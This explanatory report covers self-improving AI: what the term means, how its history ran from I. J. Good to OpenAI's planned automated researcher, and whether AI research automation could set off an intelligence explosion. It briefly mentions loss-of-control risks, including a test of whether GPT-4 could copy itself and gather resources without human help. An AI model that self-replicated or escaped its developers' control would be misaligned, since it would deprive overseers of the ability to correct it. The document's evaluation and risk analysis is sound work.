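# Self-improving AI: what its developers have said, and what the public and experts think of the risks

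## What does "self-improving AI" mean?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps make better artificial intelligence. The companies that train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it a goal, list it as a risk, and measure it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, warns in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control over it. OpenAI also grades its models for self-improvement, and in November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High", according to the blogger therandomarchivist in *2027*. Both companies now publish figures on how much of their research work AI does. Like Google DeepMind, they are frontier developers,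 meaning companies that train the most capable general models.

People use "self-improving AI" to describe anything from a chatbot that checks its own draft to a machine that designs its own replacement, and an argument about one often doesn't apply to the other. The differences are easier to see with some knowledge of how a model is made.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a network of simple calculating units joined by a vast number of connections, each with a strength called a weight. The model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts the weights to improve its output, rather than from instructions written by hand.

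Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text from across the internet. During pre-training, the model predicts how passages of text continue, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

After pre-training alone, a model does little except continue text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows this by giving two versions of one small model the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The early version treated the message as text to continue, while the version with further training treated it as a question to answer.

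That further training, called post-training, works by feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the good ones. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can do the rating instead, by testing whether the answer is right or the code runs. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, add filters, test it and release it. Often a company's own staff and systems use a model before its release, or use one that the company never releases, which is called internal deployment.

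AI researchers' job is to keep changing the training recipe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and describes his company's large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them. In a typical round of research, someone might have an idea, such as a better way to filter the training text. They write the code, train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare the two on an evaluation, a fixed set of scored tasks. Many ideas lead nowhere, but those that work go into the next big training run.

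In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI broke this job into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large pieces of the task while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces up. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI admits, but the scale is helpful because AI could take over any of these tasks in part, and some much sooner than others.

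Automation of AI research is the gradual transfer of coding, experiments and decisions from people to AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI research may be fully automated before most other work, because nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it produces a score. Decisions about what to work on have been transferred the least. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's research agents produced.

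### Five meanings of self-improvement

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers on the subject and complained that researchers use the same vocabulary for "fundamentally different ambitions". Five meanings of "self-improving AI" matter for the public debate.

In the most modest sense of the term, a model revises its own answer before giving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning, which sits up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. One model immediately answered that it was a sugar cube. Another, which writes out its reasoning first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Models of this second kind are ordinary products in late 2026. Their weights don't change when they revise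 an answer, so the improvement doesn't carry over to later answers. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and can make it worse. Almost all the newer systems of this type in their collection rely on some outside check, such as running the code.

Training a model on data that models produced changes its weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had its large model R1 write out reasoning and then used that text to train other models cheaply. Copying a stronger model in this way cannot by itself produce a model better than the strongest one. But a model can also make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed, and Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. It works well when a program can check the answers, and less well otherwise.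 Both kinds of training are now routine. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a December 2025 paper by two researchers at Meta (Weston and Foerster, 2025), described model-made data as a standard building block of frontier models.

A third meaning of "self-improvement" is AI helping human researchers with their own work. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days. This is a single example chosen by Anthropic, but frontier developers routinely use AI this way in late 2026.

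A bigger step is for AI to do most of the research while people only direct it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with a group of Claude agents, which are models given tools and left to pursue a goal. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

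In late 2026, AI does research under human direction on single, well-specified projects, but not yet across all of a company's research. By Anthropic's own count, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The last meaning is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors that then do the same, with little or no human work. No such system exists in late 2026, as far as the companies have disclosed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement, in a passage in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In May 2026, Clark put the chance of a model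 fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Researchers have built small versions of parts of the loop. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, a system called A-Evolve-Training put a mid-sized language model through four training cycles, used the results of each to choose the next experiments, and raised the model's test scores slightly. Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, was unimpressed, noting that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks it is far harder to make AI that does research on its own, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

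People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more loosely than its strict definition allows. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version from then on. An assistant that edits its own stored instructions would probably qualify. In October 2026, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". According to therandomarchivist, he was talking about researchers and models working together on the next models, which is automation of AI research.

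The strict reading is more useful for a debate about risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation does not by itself show that the process keeps itself going, because the gains from one round have to add to the capacity for the next. A whole laboratory of agents, people and computers could carry out the process, so it does not require a single program rewriting its own code. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself and has no philosophical meaning.

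### Speed and thresholds

In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up its own development so much that years of AI progress would take months or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Better AI would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would then produce better AI. This could end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

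Recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other, though people tend to speak of them as one event. Epoch AI notes that progress could speed up sharply while people are still doing part of the research. A fully automated laboratory might still move slowly if it ran short of chips. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from AI had not reached the level that would set off an explosion, but were probably approaching it. Whether an explosion happens depends largely on how much progress each extra unit of research effort produces, which researchers dispute.

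A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards, pause or report. Developers publish their thresholds, and what follows from each, in a policy called a safety framework. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. On August 7, 2026, early evidence suggested that a model named Astra might have reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking, and OpenAI confined work on the model to research environments with higher security.

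### Knowing and judging

Knowing what the companies are building is different from judging whether it is dangerous. People can learn from published sources that OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, for example, but companies often don't publish such facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most of the advanced models, and especially little about the systems that companies use only internally.

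People with the same facts disagree about whether an automated researcher would do good or harm, and more information might not settle the disagreement. Anthropic looked at its own figures on AI-written code and concluded that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reviewed the same figures and called recursive self-improvement distant and a pause a bad idea. By contrast, a physics professor called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an Associated Press report that Fortune published as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

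The same caution applies to opinion polls, since people who have never heard of recursive self-improvement might still be worried by it, and people who are worried about AI may not know what the companies are doing. In a representative survey, pollsters choose or weight respondents to match the whole adult population on traits such as age, sex and education. The margin of error is how far chance in picking respondents could plausibly have shifted a result. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, it is about three percentage points either way.

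## When did the people behind today's AI companies begin to discuss self-improvement?

They discussed it before the companies existed. Shane Legg wrote about an intelligence explosion in his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Sam Altman proposed rules for self-improving software in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. Both men drew on older writers and made their views public. At first they wrote about self-improvement mostly as a danger. By 2023 OpenAI was also planning to use AI to do AI research, and by 2025 it had set dates for doing so.

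### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, had the idea of an intelligence explosion several years before his famous 1965 paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology. This might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

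I. J. Good developed the idea of an intelligence explosion in talks to a Los Angeles conference in October 1962 and to a meeting of engineers in January 1963, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), published in the technical series *Advances in Computers*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

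The first part of the argument is true by definition, because a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work is also better at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is too strong. Progress would level off if each new machine were only slightly better than the last and much harder to design, and nothing in the passage rules this out.

Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine. His paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was wrong about the date but closer on the design. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's language models. He also expected recursive self-improvement in the strict sense,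 with ultraintelligent machines designing all later machines on principles he didn't try to guess.

Later writers often quoted Good without his condition about control, which makes a passage that was partly a warning read as a simple prediction. The versions on organism.earth and in Legg's thesis both stop just before the condition.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the founding of DeepMind

In the 2000s the person most associated with the idea was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes a machine that is better than people at designing AI and so can improve its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, and so on until it is far more intelligent than the smartest human. Good had instead described machines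 that design their successors. Yudkowsky concentrated on how to make a self-improving system safe, which he called "Friendly AI". He also argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world in this way, and the institute later published their exchange as a book.

Legg knew this work well. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) is mostly about the mathematics of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and learns to do well in a very wide range of environments. In the last chapter, Legg asked whether people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, and whether they should.

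He answered that the first was probably possible, because the human brain is small and slow by engineering standards. It runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. The wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner than the brain's nerve fibres and carried signals 4 million times faster. He admitted that designing such a machine might still be beyond human ability.

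On the second question, Legg reasoned that after a machine first credibly demonstrated general intelligence, someone would surely add computing power to build a much larger one soon afterwards. This first big step, taken by people, would lead to the explosion that Good described. The outcome might be great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He thought even a small chance of this was reason to prepare early, because by the time it looked likely there would be too little time to think the issues through.

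Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on the safe development of powerful AI, and listed Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who had written about the dangers. He had also received a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian namesake, according to dw2blog's *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009). That page advertised a public talk by Legg on topics including whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

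Legg continued to discuss self-improvement after co-founding DeepMind in 2010. In a written interview in 2011, he called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely a human-level machine was to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within hours, days or five years, he gave no number. He expected the people who understood the machine to scale it up before it improved itself. He said self-improvement might then be very fast, or might be impossible because extra computing power could bring smaller and smaller gains. He also worried that companies and governments would end up in an arms race if they began to panic in secret.

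Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reproduced on the reading site Bookmate, he suggested that Good might have been the first to set out its essentials. Bostrom's own contribution was to treat the speed of the process as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. If the system itself supplies most of the effort, that effort grows with each improvement, and whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the difficulty grows. This is more careful than Good's argument because it allows for a slow outcome.

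The book became a New York Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. The evidence about Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, is weaker. Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, a chapter of a book about a reading list attributed to Sutskever, discusses Legg's thesis together with Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The list doesn't show when Sutskever read any of them, or what he thought.

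### Altman's posts of 2015

In 2015 Altman, who was then running the start-up investment company Y Combinator, published a two-part post called *Machine intelligence* on his personal blog. The first part argued that people should fear superhuman machine intelligence, which he called "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He wrote that it might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without any ill will.

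Self-improvement was central to his view of how soon this might happen. He expected self-improving software to get better at an exponential rate, so progress might look slow and then "go vertical". Because recursive self-improvement was "a powerful force", he found it hard to say whether superhuman AI was ten years away or a hundred. He also said the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

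The second part called on all governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Altman suggested that beyond a certain point the law could require developers to work only on computers cut off from other networks, and to let outsiders review parts of their code. It could also require that self-improving software "require human intervention to move forward on each iteration". "Intervention" is vaguer than "approval", the word people sometimes remember him using. It might mean that an engineer studies each new version and decides whether to continue, or only that someone has to press a key. Either way, the software could not go through repeated rounds of improvement on its own.

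Altman thought these safeguards might prevent accidents but little else, since people would always be the weak link. He also wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities from time to time, though not their methods.

He was raising a concern and proposing a policy, and he had no AI company to promote. He thanked several people for commenting on drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. So the future heads of two frontier developers were discussing limits on self-improving software in 2015.

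### From worry to plan in 2023

By 2023 Altman was leading OpenAI, which ChatGPT had made famous. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The post warned that AGI "capable enough to accelerate its own progress" might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI expected the last stages of the transition to be fast even if it began slowly. It thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

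The post also gave a reason for building AGI anyway, and fairly soon. In a copy on a forum for AI safety researchers, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he said many at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. If AGI arrived late, the world might by then have a large stock of computing power, which the new system could use to improve very quickly. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the stock grows whether or not AI companies push ahead. If their success leads investors to pay for more chips, starting early may not keep the stock small for long.

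In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, along with the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model's risks and how it was tested. As part of this testing, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. These abilities are not self-improvement, because a copy is no better than the original, but they would matter if a self-improving system got out of its developer's control. The test is an early case of a company checking a product for independent action and publishing the result. OpenAI called the risk speculative and asked for more research on how to measure it.

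On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to automate part of its own research. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. OpenAI had no way to steer such a system. The usual post-training requires people to rate an AI's answers, which they would not be able to do for an AI much smarter than themselves.

OpenAI therefore set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", alignment being the problem of making AI follow human intentions. It gave a new team, led by Sutskever and the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the team would first train a system about as good as a human alignment researcher, and then ask it to work out how to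 align superintelligence.

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to automate AI research for the sake of safety, but a system able to do alignment research could probably also do much of the research that makes models more capable, since the daily work is similar. The announcement of the team also invited machine learning researchers and engineers to apply. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, but the idea of having AI do the research survived.

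### Dates for an automated researcher

In 2025 Altman's tone was more hopeful. In a June blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, he described AI's growing help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from an AI rewriting its own code with no human involved, so in this report's terms he was describing the automation of AI research. The word "larval" suggested that this was the first stage of something larger, which he presented as good news.

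*The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, a blog post, says that by September 2025 reports were emerging from OpenAI that its whole research programme now focused on building an automated AI researcher. It gives the company's two targets as an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also argues that the project began in March 2025, because September 2026 falls exactly halfway between that month and March 2028. This is weak evidence, as companies can choose round dates for many reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI added self-improvement to the risks that its safety framework tracks, which is a firmer sign of its thinking.

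OpenAI has since described the second target more modestly. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), it said that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers. A fully automated researcher would be a much bigger step. If AI is doing half of the research by then, OpenAI could say it had met the target, but a reader who remembered the stronger version could disagree.

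OpenAI gave similar reasons to those it gave in 2023. It believes that it needs AI systems working alongside its staff to make enough progress on alignment. But it now wants to automate research in general, whereas the earlier plan covered only alignment. By announcing dates, OpenAI also signals to investors and possible recruits that it expects to be far ahead, so the targets probably served as marketing as well as a plan. In September 2026, when the first target fell due, OpenAI published an account of how much AI was speeding up its research, and said that the public needed to understand this to have a say.

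### Was the discussion private or fringe?

In 2008, serious researchers largely ignored the idea of self-improving AI. Legg described the subject as "almost taboo" among researchers and noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. But even then the audience included influential people. Speakers at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who later invested in DeepMind. After Bostrom's best-seller, it is hard to call the idea fringe or confined to insiders.

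The discussion was public. Good published in a technical series, Legg in a thesis and Altman on an open blog. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he often raised the timing and risks of AGI with DeepMind job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said in the same article that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. Government officials also had access to the idea. Slides from October 2023 on the website of the US Department of Energy (2023) include OpenAI's sentence about AGI that speeds up its own progress, and also cover fusion reactors and nuclear weapons design.

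In 2023, when Altman was running the company behind ChatGPT, someone reposted his essays on an online forum under the title *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. The essays had been publicly available online for eight years, but the poster remarked that surprisingly few people had read them.

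## Why do some AI researchers expect self-improvement to speed up progress sharply, and why do others doubt it?

Researchers who expect a sharp speed-up think AI systems will soon do AI research and build better AI, which will then do more research. Those who doubt it think good ideas, computing power, data or time will run short first. Most people on both sides accept that AI already speeds up parts of the work. They disagree about whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner.

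### The argument for an explosion

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues set out the case in detail. Their paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's neural networks. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about what AI can do inside their companies, but those companies have also staked a great deal on automating research.

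The argument for a sharp speedup starts with the number of researchers. A frontier developer employs thousands at most. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person a day. Those chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. It assumes that the AI is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI uses all of these chips for research, leaving none for its customers.

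This workforce would then improve the software. A more efficient model lets the same chips run more copies, and a more capable model makes each copy a better researcher. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years. The explosion they have in mind could therefore happen without more chips.

They also point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. This makes it plausible that many more researchers would speed it up, but doesn't prove it, because a company that is short of chips could lose a lot by cutting staff and still gain little by hiring more.

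### How the returns to research decide the outcome

The size of the workforce matters less than whether it grows faster than the work gets harder. Researchers express this as the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses r to argue that automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

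If software efficiency (A) grows as total research effort to date (E) raised to the power r, then doubling A requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r). That is about 1.6 if r is 1.5, and about 2.7 if r is 0.7.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Whenever A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much work gets done each day. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, so at twice the speed it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use.

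| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.5, 3.6, 2.8, 2.3 | about 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 45 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5, 6.1, 8.2, 11.0 | about 20 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r stayed at 1.5, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 22 months. Nobody expects this, because software must eventually approach physical limits, at which point r falls below 1. It is unclear how much software can improve before then.

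The calculation assumes that people no longer do any of the research, that r stays constant, and that a shortage of chips or data never holds up the work. It also assumes that twice as many AI researchers achieve twice as much, without duplicating each other's efforts. Less obviously, it assumes that r is similar for running a model and for training one. The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model, but existing estimates of r are based on how much it takes to train one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the returns are similar.

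Their own calculation uses a more general formula, in which r is λ divided by β. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Using averages from past research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, they find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of this kind usually cap λ at 1, since researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, there would still be an explosion, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

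### Diminishing returns

In fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI developers have also used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once.

Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for their estimates of r. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. These are all above 1, but very uncertain. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two areas go down to 0.73 and 0.38.

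Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data behind these figures are weak. They estimated research effort from the number of papers published in each area. This misses ideas that come from other areas. For example, one technique in language models drew heavily on work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

Chan and colleagues also point out that companies' computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements from post-training and better tools, which could make the true r higher.

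Other methods give values closer to 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's staff, computing and software efficiency from 2022 to 2025 imply an r slightly below 1. Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. Their conclusion is reasonable given the estimates they cite, but the figures taken together are too close to the threshold to settle the question.

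### Computing power for experiments

Millions of AI systems doing research would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of frontier developers' research spending goes on computing. In a standard economic formula, this means that adding researchers without adding chips raises research effort only a third as fast. It also cuts r to a third, from 1.2 to 1.9 down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so progress slows down. Chan and colleagues cite the higher figures and discuss computing separately, but those figures alone make the case look stronger than Ho and Whitfill found it.

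How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily chips and researchers can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that time compared with researchers' pay, and the estimate is based on how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff in response. A value above 1 means that one can replace the other fairly easily, and a value near 0 means that neither can replace the other at all.

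Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from one model and −0.10 from another. The first model counts computing power itself. The second counts the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and each of these takes more computing power as those models grow. If the second model is right, extra AI researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

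It is unclear which model is right, and the data are poor for both. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's computing for research was a third of its computing for training in every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, both results could be wrong.

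Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, examined whether better algorithms could produce an intelligence explosion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He reported that the algorithms that help large models most also need the most computing to find and test. However, researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger models because they expected to have ever more chips. If the number of chips were fixed, they might look for different algorithms.

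Software progress might speed up dramatically even if chips are scarce. In the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, works through a formula in which chips limit progress. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, but that would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

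### Data

Chan and colleagues expect that by 2028 internet text will be growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful training examples for models that outperform them. Some researchers suspect that better data account for most of what looks like progress in algorithms. Ho and Whitfill note that, if so, an explosion would be less likely.

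The main answer is data made by models, which works best where a program can check the results. Some AI research can be checked this way, because an agent can change some code, run it and measure whether training got faster. Checking results in biology instead requires laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive.

AI might therefore improve very quickly at some things and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that help improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy. In their model, narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, with rapid advances in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields. The narrow gains might still spread, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

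### Tasks that AI can't do

If AI speeds up nine out of ten research tasks, the tenth limits how fast the research can go. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points to a bigger weakness in models, which rarely come up with interesting hypotheses. It also suggests that they may not need to, because a brilliant researcher with thousands of automated assistants could test far more ideas. But people would still have to negotiate which ideas get computing power, and that is harder to automate than coding.

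Tadepalli objects to the simple r calculation on similar grounds. The calculation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to improve quickly enough in two ways, and neither can make up for the other. AI has to become cheaper to run, so that more AI systems can do research, and it has to learn to do more of the tasks, so that work left to people doesn't slow down the rest. Tadepalli measured progress on learning tasks by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have recently doubled every four to seven months, which is probably fast enough. The estimated return for this second kind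 of improvement is 3.45, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values too low for an explosion.

Efficiency, with its return of 1.07, is therefore the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli ran simulations that varied every input across its range of uncertainty, and 49% of them ended in an explosion. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurement would help a great deal. The model leaves out any shortage of computing for training and experiments, so 49% could be too high.

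### Training time

A training run for a frontier model can take three months or more. In the table above, with r at 1.5, the third doubling takes 2.8 months, which is already less than one such run. The later doublings could happen on schedule only if developers made training runs much shorter or improved models without training new ones from scratch.

Ord studied this problem mathematically. He calls the time needed to get from one AI to its successor the generation time. If it stays fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach the vertical climb that some models predict. A vertical climb requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord expects a period of very fast growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

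This makes the most extreme outcomes less likely, but four generations of AI in a year could still be very disruptive if each were a large improvement. Developers can also improve an existing model through post-training, and more efficient methods reduce the training a model needs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either could go.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's AI improves research enough for progress to speed up without more people or chips. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their rough calculation, for progress to speed up this way, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

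They estimate that productivity has actually risen by at most about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A rate of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from a survey of the staff's own impressions.

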